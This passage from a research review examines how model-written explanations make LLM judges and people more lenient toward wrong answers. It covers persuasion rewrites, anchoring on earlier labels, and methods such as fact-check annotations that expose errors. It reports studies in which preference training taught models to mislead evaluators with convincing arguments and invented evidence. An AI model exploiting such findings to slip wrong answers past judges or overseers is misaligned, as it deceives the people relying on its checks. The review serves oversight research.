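Judges often reversed even confident rejections when they saw an explanation. Judges that had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted it 36–39% of the time when given one, and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. A few of these reversals would have happened anyway, since any change to the prompt can change a model's verdict. When meaningless filler replaced the explanation, the judges accepted 10% of these answers.

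Cai and colleagues also had the reasoning rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats. This lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than an ordinary justification did. The most rhetorical techniques did not have larger effects than the least rhetorical ones.

### Accepting more or discriminating better?

The judges also rejected fewer of the right answers, 12.6% with post-hoc explanations compared with 23.3% without. They might have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no decisions, measures these two effects separately.

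Suppose each answer seems correct to the judge to some degree, and the judge accepts it if that degree is above a cut-off. Right answers seem more correct on average, but some wrong answers seem more correct than some right ones. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. At *c* = 0, the judge is as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. A negative *c* means the judge accepts answers more readily.

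Both can be calculated from the rejection rates:

- *d′* = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)
- *c* = ½ [*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) + *z*(share of right answers rejected)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Without explanations, *z*(0.424) = −0.192 and *z*(0.233) = −0.729, so *d′* is 0.54 and *c* is −0.46. With post-hoc explanations, the two *z* values are −0.533 and −1.146, so *d′* is 0.61 and *c* is −0.84.

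The table applies the same calculation to the average rates in every condition.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| CoT explanation | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
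| Filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

A *d′* of 0.54 is low. Given one right and one wrong answer, a judge at that level would find the right one more convincing about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% at 0.61. The criterion changes much more than *d′* does.

Cai and colleagues got similar results when they calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged across judges. The criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 with post-hoc explanations and 0.45 with CoT, and both shifts are statistically clear. Discriminability rose by 0.04 with post-hoc explanations (margin of error −0.16 to +0.26) and by 0.09 with CoT (−0.10 to +0.31), so the true effect could be a modest improvement or a small decline.

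Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges' gains on right answers offset most of their extra mistakes on wrong ones. The net change depends on the share of answers that are wrong, *w*. Post-hoc explanations change accuracy by 10.7 × (1 − *w*) − 12.7 × *w* points, which is positive whenever *w* is below about 46%. With a quarter of the answers wrong, the same judges would become nearly five points more accurate while missing more of the errors. Overall accuracy could therefore easily mislead someone who wants a judge to catch errors.

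### What in the explanation moved the judges?

The last two rows of the table are controls. The filler mentions "key visual elements" and careful analysis but never refers to the question. It made the judges slightly more inclined to reject, so the presence of explanatory prose alone does not explain the shift towards acceptance.

In the other control, the judges saw reasoning from a different question of the same type, such as a comment on Tajikistan's disease burden attached to an unrelated chart. All 14 judges became more inclined to reject answers, and on average they rejected more than half of the right ones. Irrelevant text would not have affected a judge that assessed only the answer, so the judges apparently assessed the reasoning too, as in Zhang and Wu's experiment with corrupted rationales.

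Discriminability stays between 0.54 and 0.62 in every row, whether the text supports the answer, is uninformative or concerns another question. The text changed how readily the judges accepted answers but hardly affected how well they told right from wrong. But the judges did use the images. When 11 of them saw a blank picture instead, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

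On average, the judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves, so many could not have checked the answers well. Cai and colleagues therefore also used 70 easy questions, which the judges got right 93% of the time, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of these answers without an explanation and 77–78% with a persuasive one, the only kind tested on this set. The drop was about half as large as on the harder questions, so knowing the answer partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations.

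For the six judges who rated both layouts, explanations raised ratings of wrong answers more when the explanation and answer formed a single text, with the answer in the last sentence, than when they were in separate fields. On a scale from 0 to 100, post-hoc explanations raised the ratings by 23 points in the single text and 14 in separate fields, and CoT raised them by 20 and 14. Chatbots usually answer in a single text, so the main experiment may understate the effect in ordinary use.

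### Two judges that did not accept more

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with post-hoc explanations and to 63.5% with CoT. Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5% with post-hoc explanations and to 34.4% with CoT.

Neither result clearly shows a judge using the reasons to find the error. Pro's criterion moved towards rejection by about the same small amount with either kind of explanation and with filler unrelated to the question, so the content seems to have made no difference. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with *d′* rising by 0.50 with post-hoc explanations and 0.22 with CoT, but filler raised it by 0.29, more than CoT did.

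The reasoning settings may have helped Pro. Cai and colleagues ran each commercial judge at the lowest level of reasoning its provider allowed, which was "low" for Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. Pro may therefore have worked through more of the problem before giving its verdict. This cannot explain Luna's result, because Luna ran without reasoning.

On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, both judges behaved more like the other judges. With post-hoc explanations, Luna's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8%, and Pro's fell from 92.5% to 90.8%. These drops are much smaller than the average drop of 20 points among the eight open-source judges.

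### One-sentence remedies

Cai and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions for ten judges. The table shows average rejection rates when the judges also saw a CoT explanation.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no added instruction | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| CoT explanation, no added instruction | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.8% | 13.7% |
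| Work out your own answer first | 26.8% | 11.2% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| The explanation may bias you | 24.3% | 10.9% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 22.8% | 10.5% |

The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it recovered less than half of the lost rejections. Two-thirds of its average gain came from two small Gemma models, whose rejection rates rose by more than 20 points. The other eight judges gained less than 3 points on average.

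The instruction also worked by moving the criterion back. Calculated from the average rates, *d′* was 0.59 with and without it, while *c* went from −1.00 to −0.80. None of the other four raised *d′* by more than 0.01. The judges rejected more wrong answers only by also rejecting more right ones.

The prompt told the judges to output only their verdict, so a judge without hidden reasoning had nowhere to work out an answer first or write the summary. We can therefore learn little from these results about a judge that actually solves the problem before it reads the explanation. Solving it first seems more promising, since it gives the judge an answer to compare with. Rewriting the explanation itself is a separate approach.

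### Long reasoning traces and stronger judges

JUPE's chains of thought are short and tidy. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) used the longer traces that reasoning models write before they answer. Ten judges assessed text answers to factual and mathematical questions, with and without the trace. The experiment had no post-hoc condition, so it tests only chain-of-thought explanations.

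The next table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The small model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of them correctly. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers instead gives rejection rates comparable to those for JUPE.

| Judge | Wrong rejected, answer only | Wrong rejected, with trace | Right rejected, answer only | Right rejected, with trace |
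|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge showed the JUPE pattern more strongly. The two judges in the bottom rows showed the opposite pattern and caught many more errors. Tu and colleagues interpret this as stronger models using the reasoning as evidence. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%.

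But these judges also rejected far more right answers. By the signal-detection formulas, Claude's *d′* fell from 1.88 to 1.59 and DeepSeek's from 1.49 to 1.40, while both criteria moved sharply towards rejection. Accuracy rose because the judges rejected more answers of both kinds and more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. With only 116 right answers, the declines in *d′* are imprecise, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect if the judges were using the trace to separate right answers from wrong ones.

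The wording of the task may have contributed. Judges had to answer "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so "uncertain" covered doubt as well as disagreement. Reasoning traces often contain doubt. In one example, Qwen3-8B answers that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but its trace mentions that some sources might give 1957, which is the correct year. This gives a judge good reason to be less sure, but it would do so even if 1958 were correct. A post-hoc justification would probably leave out 1957.

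Stronger judges were not reliably sceptical either. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, GPT-4o's rejection of wrong answers fell from 83% to 13%, and Claude's from 88% to 37%. Claude also rejected more right answers (22%, up from 8%), so it became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when they are wrong.

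They also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's traces. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, even though the answers had not changed. Like the mismatched reasoning in JUPE, this suggests that the judge was partly grading the quality of the text.

### When the judge sees only an earlier wrong label

A wrong answer can influence a judge even when no explanation comes with it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 441 real cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each case compliant, drifting or prohibited. A small classifier, Llama-3-8B, had mislabelled 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 judged those cases again.

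Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 either the case alone or the case with metadata containing the earlier, wrong label and a note that this was a repeat attempt. They ran both conditions with the ordinary prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step first, and with a warning to disregard the metadata. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the correct label.

| Prompt | Corrected, no metadata | Corrected, wrong label shown |
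|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Judge reasons step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Warning to disregard metadata | 29.7% | 22.5% |

The metadata roughly halved the number of corrections. The note about a repeat attempt did not reduce corrections by itself (23.0%), so the drop came from the rest of the metadata, most likely the label.

Yet GPT-4.1 gave the *same* wrong label in 65.8% of cases without seeing that label, and in 81.5% after seeing it. Most of the apparent sticking to the earlier answer was therefore two models independently making the same mistake, or perhaps disagreeing with the human labels in the same way. The metadata accounted for only about 16 percentage points. Hong and Roth's experiment doesn't allow this comparison because its judges saw the original answer in both phases.

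### The judge's reasoning and the model's reasoning

In this experiment, the judge writes its own step-by-step reasoning about the case before reaching a verdict. A chain of thought in JUPE comes from the model that gave the answer, and it always ends by supporting that answer. Although both are called "chain of thought", evidence that one helps is not evidence about whether the other does.

GPT-4.1's own reasoning raised the correction rate both with and without the metadata. Even with the reasoning, the wrong label still lowered that rate by 14 points. With both reasoning and the wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected about as many cases as it did with neither.

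Part of the gain came from GPT-4.1 disagreeing with the classifier more often in general. On the 219 cases that the classifier had labelled correctly, reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0% when it saw no metadata. Across all 441 cases, reasoning raised the number it got right from 215 (48.8%) to 231 (52.4%), a much smaller improvement than the rise from 21.6% to 36.9% on the cases the classifier had labelled incorrectly.

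When Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a false label for those 219 cases, it changed 10.2% of its previously correct verdicts to that label. This rose to 13.4% with step-by-step reasoning and fell to 4.3% with the warning. In a separate test, in which GPT-4.1 marked a summary out of five, a low earlier score lowered its mark by 0.43. The drop grew to 0.63 with reasoning and stayed at about 0.43 with the warning.

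Cai and colleagues had six open-source judges think step by step before rating an answer that came with a post-hoc explanation. The explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 when the judges did not reason first. But the judges' reasoning alone had already raised those ratings from 55.5 to 61.9, so wrong answers with explanations ended up with a higher rating when the judges reasoned (73) than when they did not (70).

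### Why prediction and verification give opposite results

Hong and Roth found that explanations made judges less likely to repeat a model's wrong answer, while the JUPE judges became more likely to accept one. The two results are compatible, as the hummingbird example shows. A judge who relies on the model's figure of 0.1 g will predict "yes" about the grain of rice, which counts as moving away from the wrong answer, but will also accept the wrong answer about the pea. Hong and Roth later told their judge to rely on the model's first answer even if it was incorrect. That instruction suits a predictor, but it would lead a verifier to accept wrong answers.

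The judges also had different information apart from the explanation. Without an explanation, a predictor has only a "no" to a different question, so almost any detail about the model's beliefs is useful. JUPE's judges already had the image, which contained the evidence they needed, and the explanation competed with it. StrategyQA questions also depend on general knowledge that a strong judge often has, whereas JUPE's judges could answer only about half of the main questions themselves.

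"Sticking" with a wrong answer means something different in each experiment. In the prediction experiment, the judge predicts that the model will give its earlier answer to a new question, which is correct whenever the model does so. In JUPE, the judge accepts a wrong answer to the question at hand, which is always a mistake. In the messaging experiment, the judge chooses the same wrong label as the model for the same case, often without having seen the model's label. Because the measures differ, a fall of 0.20 in the prediction experiment cannot offset a rise of 13 points in JUPE.

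No judge in these experiments gave both a prediction and a verdict after reading the same explanation. If reliance on the explanation causes both results, then among judges who cannot check the facts, the explanations that reduce anchoring the most should also increase acceptance of the wrong answer the most.

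## What makes an error visible in an explanation?

Explanations made most machine judges more lenient, but an explanation can also help a judge reject a wrong answer if part of it reveals the mistake. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the term "error verifiability" for how well an explanation lets a reader tell whether the answer is correct. They tried several ways to improve it, but only two worked, both of which added information that the original explanation lacked.

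### A balanced score

A judge, or "rater", first sees a question and a model's answer and says whether the answer is correct. It also judges the same answer with the explanation attached. Its first verdict sorts the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers that it accepted without the explanation (errors it first missed)
- wrong answers that it rejected
- right answers that it rejected
- right answers that it accepted

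For each group, Zhu and colleagues take the share of answers that the rater judges correctly when given the explanation. The balanced score is the plain average of the four shares.

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions. A rater who accepts every answer is 90% accurate but misses every wrong answer, so its four shares are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and it scores 0.5. A rater who rejects every answer also scores 0.5, as does one who ignores the explanation and repeats its first verdict (0, 1, 0, 1). A rater scores above 0.5 only if the share of its wrong first verdicts that it corrects is larger than the share of its correct ones that it reverses.

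The score is better suited to comparing one explanation with another than to showing that an explanation is better than none. The raters had to answer yes or no at once whenever they saw an explanation, but could reason for about 190 words first when they didn't. Zhu and colleagues chose this setup because it came closest to how people judged the answers in a small study, though it means the verdicts with and without an explanation differ in more than the explanation.

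The questions came from five benchmarks, 200 from each: GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH500 (competition maths), MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro (exam questions), and TruthfulQA, which targets questions that models tend to get confidently wrong. The raters were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the scores are averages over the three.

### What training changes

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu and OLMo, through training. The base version has only learned to continue text. Fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good responses, and preference training makes it favour the kind of response that was preferred when two were compared. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K.

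| | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu's accuracy | 32.4% | 65.9% | 82.2% | 88.2% |
| Wrong answers, first accepted | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Wrong answers, first rejected | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
| Right answers, first rejected | 0.633 | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| Right answers, first accepted | 0.716 | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Balanced score | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.839 |

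Zhu and colleagues conclude that training raises accuracy but barely changes the score, which is true of the later stages. Between the fine-tuned version and the final release, accuracy rose by 10 points and the score by only 0.02, averaged over both models and four benchmarks. From the base version to the final release, however, the score rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 0.10. All of that gain came from right answers, because the raters became better at confirming those but no better at catching wrong ones.

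Preference training seems to have made errors harder to catch. Raters caught a smaller share of wrong answers from the preference-trained version than from the fine-tuned version in 14 of 16 cases, and accepted a larger share of right answers in 14 of 16. This greater acceptance of both kinds of answer resembles the shift in criterion that Cai and colleagues measured. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, which removes signs of error that raters could have used.

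Another possible explanation is that the errors Tulu stopped making were the easiest to spot, since its errors on GSM8K fell from 34% to 18% of its answers at this stage. The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 is also uncertain. For the final release of Tulu, Zhu and colleagues report the corresponding share as 0.656 in their training results and 0.506 in their comparison of models, although Tulu's accuracy is the same in both. The agreement across 14 of the 16 cases is better evidence than any single figure.

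An older experiment with people avoided the first problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after preference training. They measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both times. For questions about long passages, people accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers before the training and 65–70% after it. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy.

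Wen and colleagues also found that, before the training, the model sometimes began by defending option A and ended up defending option B, or invented evidence unrelated to its answer. After the training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people wrote for them. Readers had been relying on visible slips, and the training removed many of those slips without removing the underlying errors.

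### More accurate models

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the more accurate ones tended to score lower. On GSM8K, the three least accurate models scored 0.760 to 0.804. The other four, which were right 93 to 98% of the time, scored 0.569 to 0.653. Size doesn't explain the difference, because one of the four, Qwen3-8B, is about as small as the three less accurate models.

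The trend has exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90% of the MATH500 questions correctly and had the highest score on that benchmark, 0.833. The trend also rests on very few errors in places. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 got about 2% of MATH500 wrong, which amounts to three or four questions. With the explanations, the raters caught almost none of the errors they had first missed.

If a strong model gets a question wrong, a small rater probably will too. The low scores therefore show that a strong model's remaining errors are hard for such a rater to see, but not that the model's explanations make errors harder to see than a weaker model's would. To test that, Zhu and colleagues would have to compare the models on questions that all of the models got wrong.

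### Rewriting without new information

Zhu and colleagues next had Tulu rewrite the explanations of three small models without changing the answers. One style split the reasoning into numbered steps, each with a single calculation or claim, another made the language more formal and consistent, and the third cut repetition. The effects on MATH500 and the factual benchmarks were small and mixed. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the score for all three models. The drop was largest on the errors that the raters had first missed, where the share they then caught fell by 0.13 on average. Perhaps the rewriting removed the kind of slip that had helped Wen and colleagues' readers spot errors.

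In the hummingbird example, a restyled explanation might put "a hummingbird weighs 0.1 g" on its own line. That would make the claim easier to find, but a rater who didn't already know the real weight still wouldn't know it.

For people, being able to find the claim may be enough. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates solutions to GSM8K problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive layouts, such as a diagram of the steps. Accuracy in judging the solutions was 73.5% with the text and 80.6 to 85.6% with the layouts. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The stronger evidence is that students found the faulty step in 79 to 85% of cases with the layouts, compared with 66%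 with the text. These were grade-school problems with the figures displayed alongside, so the students had what they needed to check each step.

Adding doubt to the wording did little. Zhu and colleagues ranked responses by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain, varying the share from none to all. The score usually peaked at one of these extremes, whereas it should have peaked in between if the model's confidence had tracked its errors. The gains were typically below 0.02. Hedging only the least confident responses misses errors the model is sure of, such as a (hypothetical) claim that hummingbirds weigh 0.1 g.

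Generating five responses and picking one by its length, number of steps or confidence did not reliably help either. Picking the response with the most reasoning steps raised the score for all three models on MATH500, by 0.026 to 0.047, but for only one on MMLU-Pro.

### Comparing several solutions

The first method that worked, reflect-and-rephrase, looks for disagreement between several responses to the same question:

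1. Collect alternative responses to the question.
2. Have Tulu compare the original response with the alternatives. It notes whether the answers agree, where the reasoning differs and which steps might be wrong.
3. Have Tulu rewrite the original explanation so that these doubts are visible. It must keep the original answer and must not mention the other responses.

If one response gives the hummingbird's weight as 0.1 g and others give 2 g, the rewritten explanation can include a warning that the weight is uncertain and may be 2 g. Its answer is still "no", but the warning gives the rater a reason to reject that answer.

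The table shows the change averaged over the three models and, for restyling, also over the three styles. The last column covers only the wrong answers that the raters had accepted without an explanation. The table also includes the second successful method, oracle-rephrase, which Zhu and colleagues tried only on factual questions.

| Benchmark | Rewriting method | Change in balanced score | Change on errors first missed |
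|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Restyling | −0.041 | −0.129 |
| GSM8K | Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.053 | +0.140 |
| MATH500 | Restyling | +0.010 | +0.012 |
| MATH500 | Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.042 | +0.079 |
| MMLU | Restyling | +0.017 | +0.008 |
| MMLU | Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| MMLU | Oracle-rephrase | +0.066 | +0.167 |
| TruthfulQA | Restyling | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| TruthfulQA | Reflect-and-rephrase | −0.030 | −0.164 |
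| TruthfulQA | Oracle-rephrase | +0.044 | +0.041 |

Reflect-and-rephrase raised the score for every model on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. The gains came mostly from raters catching more errors, though for OLMo on MATH500 they came more from raters confirming right answers. For Llama on MATH500, the raters also rejected slightly more right answers than before.

On TruthfulQA, the method made errors harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues think this is because a factual explanation consists of separate claims that each need checking, while a calculation can be checked for consistency. A misconception shared across responses would make errors even harder to catch. If every response gives the weight as 0.1 g, comparing them reveals no disagreement, and the rewritten explanation may state the figure more confidently than the original did.

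### Checking the facts

Oracle-rephrase brings in a stronger model as a fact-checker:

1. Have Tulu list the claims in the explanation that someone could check.
2. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each claim as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, with a short reason.
3. Have Tulu rewrite the explanation with a visible note after each claim that is incorrect or not verifiable, and keep the answer.

The hummingbird explanation would then read roughly, "A hummingbird weighs 0.1 g (NOTE: even the smallest weighs about 2 g)." The score rose for all three models on both factual benchmarks, by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA. The raters still missed many errors. Of Tulu's wrong answers on MMLU that they had first missed, they caught 40% with the original explanations and 59% with the annotated ones.

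This method partly replaces the rater's judgment with the fact-checker's. The instructions don't exclude the final answer from the list of claims, so some notes may have just told the rater that the answer was wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version in which Claude gave only its verdict on the answer, so it's unclear how much pointing to the faulty claim helps. Anyone with access to the stronger model could also ask it the question directly.

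Other evidence also suggests that pointing to a specific claim helps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits verification between a component that proposes possible errors and another that checks each proposal. Its results suggest that checking one named error is easier than deciding whether a whole solution is valid.

The judge also needs a way to check the explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges assessed solutions to programming problems and to ARC puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from worked examples. The judge can try a proposed rule on each example, so an invented one is hard to pass off. It is much easier to mislead a judge with an invented account of what a program does if the judge doesn't run the program.

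### Does it matter whether the explanation comes first?

Zhu and colleagues always placed the explanation before the answer, so their experiment does not compare chain-of-thought (CoT) with post-hoc explanations. But their results suggest that the information an explanation discloses may matter more than its position. A post-hoc explanation that gives the weight as 0.1 g is easier to refute than a chain of thought that says only that hummingbirds are tiny.

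In both successful methods, Tulu wrote the new explanations after the answers were set, yet they exposed errors better than the original reasoning did. This is not a fair comparison of post-hoc explanations with chain-of-thought, because the rewritten explanations drew on other responses or on a fact-checker, which ordinary post-hoc explanations lack.

A model can also learn to write checkable text for an answer that is already settled. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trained one model to solve maths problems. They then trained a second to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model could verify them, while training the smaller model on convincing arguments for wrong answers. The rewritten solutions were about as accurate as the first model's (56.9% compared with 57.0%). A single model trained to be both correct and checkable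 reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

A chain of thought may still reveal more by default than a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes down intermediate results in order to use them. But Cai and colleagues' judges rejected about as many wrong answers with either kind of explanation. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes training models to state intermediate claims that a lightweight checker can test, even when the model doesn't need them to reach the answer. Developers could also require such claims in post-hoc explanations.

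## Do people respond to explanations as LLM judges do?

Like most LLM judges, people accept an answer more readily when it comes with an explanation. But when the task was to predict a model's next answer, explanations improved the LLM judges' predictions, while they mostly just made people more confident. Only one of the studies below compares reasoning written before an answer with a justification written after it, and it is too small to show which is better for people.

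### Twenty-eight volunteers predict GPT-4

Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The task used 50 of GPT-4's answers, each paired with seven follow-up questions, one of each type. Participants predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without an explanation and then with a chain-of-thought (CoT) or post-hoc one. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

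Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. The table shows people's accuracy by type of follow-up and how often their predictions matched those of the weaker machine judge.

| Follow-up set | Accuracy, without explanation | Accuracy, with explanation | Agreement, without explanation | Agreement, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
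| By GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| By Llama-3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Presupposition flip | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Contextualization | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Lexical substitution | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Scalar adjustment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Hong and Roth report evaluating 100 questions of each type, which would mean 700 predictions in each phase. The difference in accuracy would then have a standard error of about 0.026, ignoring that the same people made both sets of predictions. But the agreement rates are fractions with a denominator of 49 or 50, so there may have been only 350 predictions per phase, with a standard error of about 0.037. Either way, a gain of 0.020 could easily be due to chance.

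The instructions may have inflated people's confidence. They described the explanation as "the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question", but the sample screen shows its reasoning for the starter question. Anyone who believed the instructions would have had good reason to feel sure of their prediction. Unlike the LLM judges, people had also committed to a prediction in the first phase, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

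Participants justified each prediction in a sentence or two, and their comments show how an explanation could help or mislead. Some people applied a criterion from the explanation to the follow-up. One participant read that the US school lunch programme provides free or cheaper meals to *eligible* students, and inferred that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch. Others relied on a persuasive detail that did not matter. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this comment to show how people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction.

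The LLM judges gained much more than people did. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because only the LLM judges could abstain, and they got no point when they did. But even with half a point for each abstention, the weaker judge gained 0.157 from GPT-4's chains of thought on GPT-4's follow-ups, where people gained 0.01.

Hong and Roth do not report how often people repeated GPT-4's wrong answers, and they do not separate the human results by kind of explanation. Their evidence that explanations help a judge move away from a wrong answer therefore comes only from LLM judges.

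### How far did people and machine judges agree?

The weaker judge matched people's predictions 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The stronger judge matched them about 57% of the time on average, both with and without explanations. Two raters who answered yes or no at random would agree half the time.

The weaker judge may have disagreed with people mostly because people made more mistakes at the task than it did. If a judge predicted GPT-4 perfectly, its agreement with people would equal people's accuracy, and the two figures are within about 0.03 of each other in 10 of the 14 comparisons in the table.

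The stronger judge's figures are hard to believe. With explanations, it agreed with people on 48% of the contextualized questions. People were right on 82% of these, and in the main experiment the judge was right on 82 to 83% of GPT-4's. Two raters who are each right on 82% of the same questions must both be right on at least 64%, so they can't agree on just 48%. Either the judge did far worse on these 50 questions than on the full set, or the figures contain an error.

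### Do people accept more wrong answers?

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and others showed with older AI systems that explanations can make people agree with a computer whether or not it is right. Chenglei Si and others later found the same with language models' explanations, in a fact-checking study with 16 people per condition.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with advice from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The explanations were post-hoc, since the researchers got them by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct.

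Most of the questions had two possible answers, so giving a different answer from Theta's meant rejecting Theta's answer. The table also includes discriminability (*d′*) and the decision criterion (*c*), the two signal-detection measures used for the machine judges.

| Text shown with Theta's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
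| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative *d′* values mean that people found Theta's wrong answers more convincing than its right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Because these questions are misleading, people may do better on ordinary ones.

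Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, as they did with the machine judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment. People's rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for the machine judges, but people rejected so few wrong answers to begin with that the rate had little room to fall.

Sources helped people more than explanations did, because people with sources rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. They clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, but a controlled comparison showed the overall benefit of sources.

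Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the difference could partly reflect the questions in which they occurred.

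### What happens when people do move away?

Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't guarantee finding the right one, especially when there are more than two options. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. The model's explanations were again post-hoc.

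People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 39% of cases, a wrong answer with the right one in 33%, and one wrong answer with another in 28%. The models were right only about half the time overall, so people were somewhat more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones, but their changes still slightly reduced the number of right answers.

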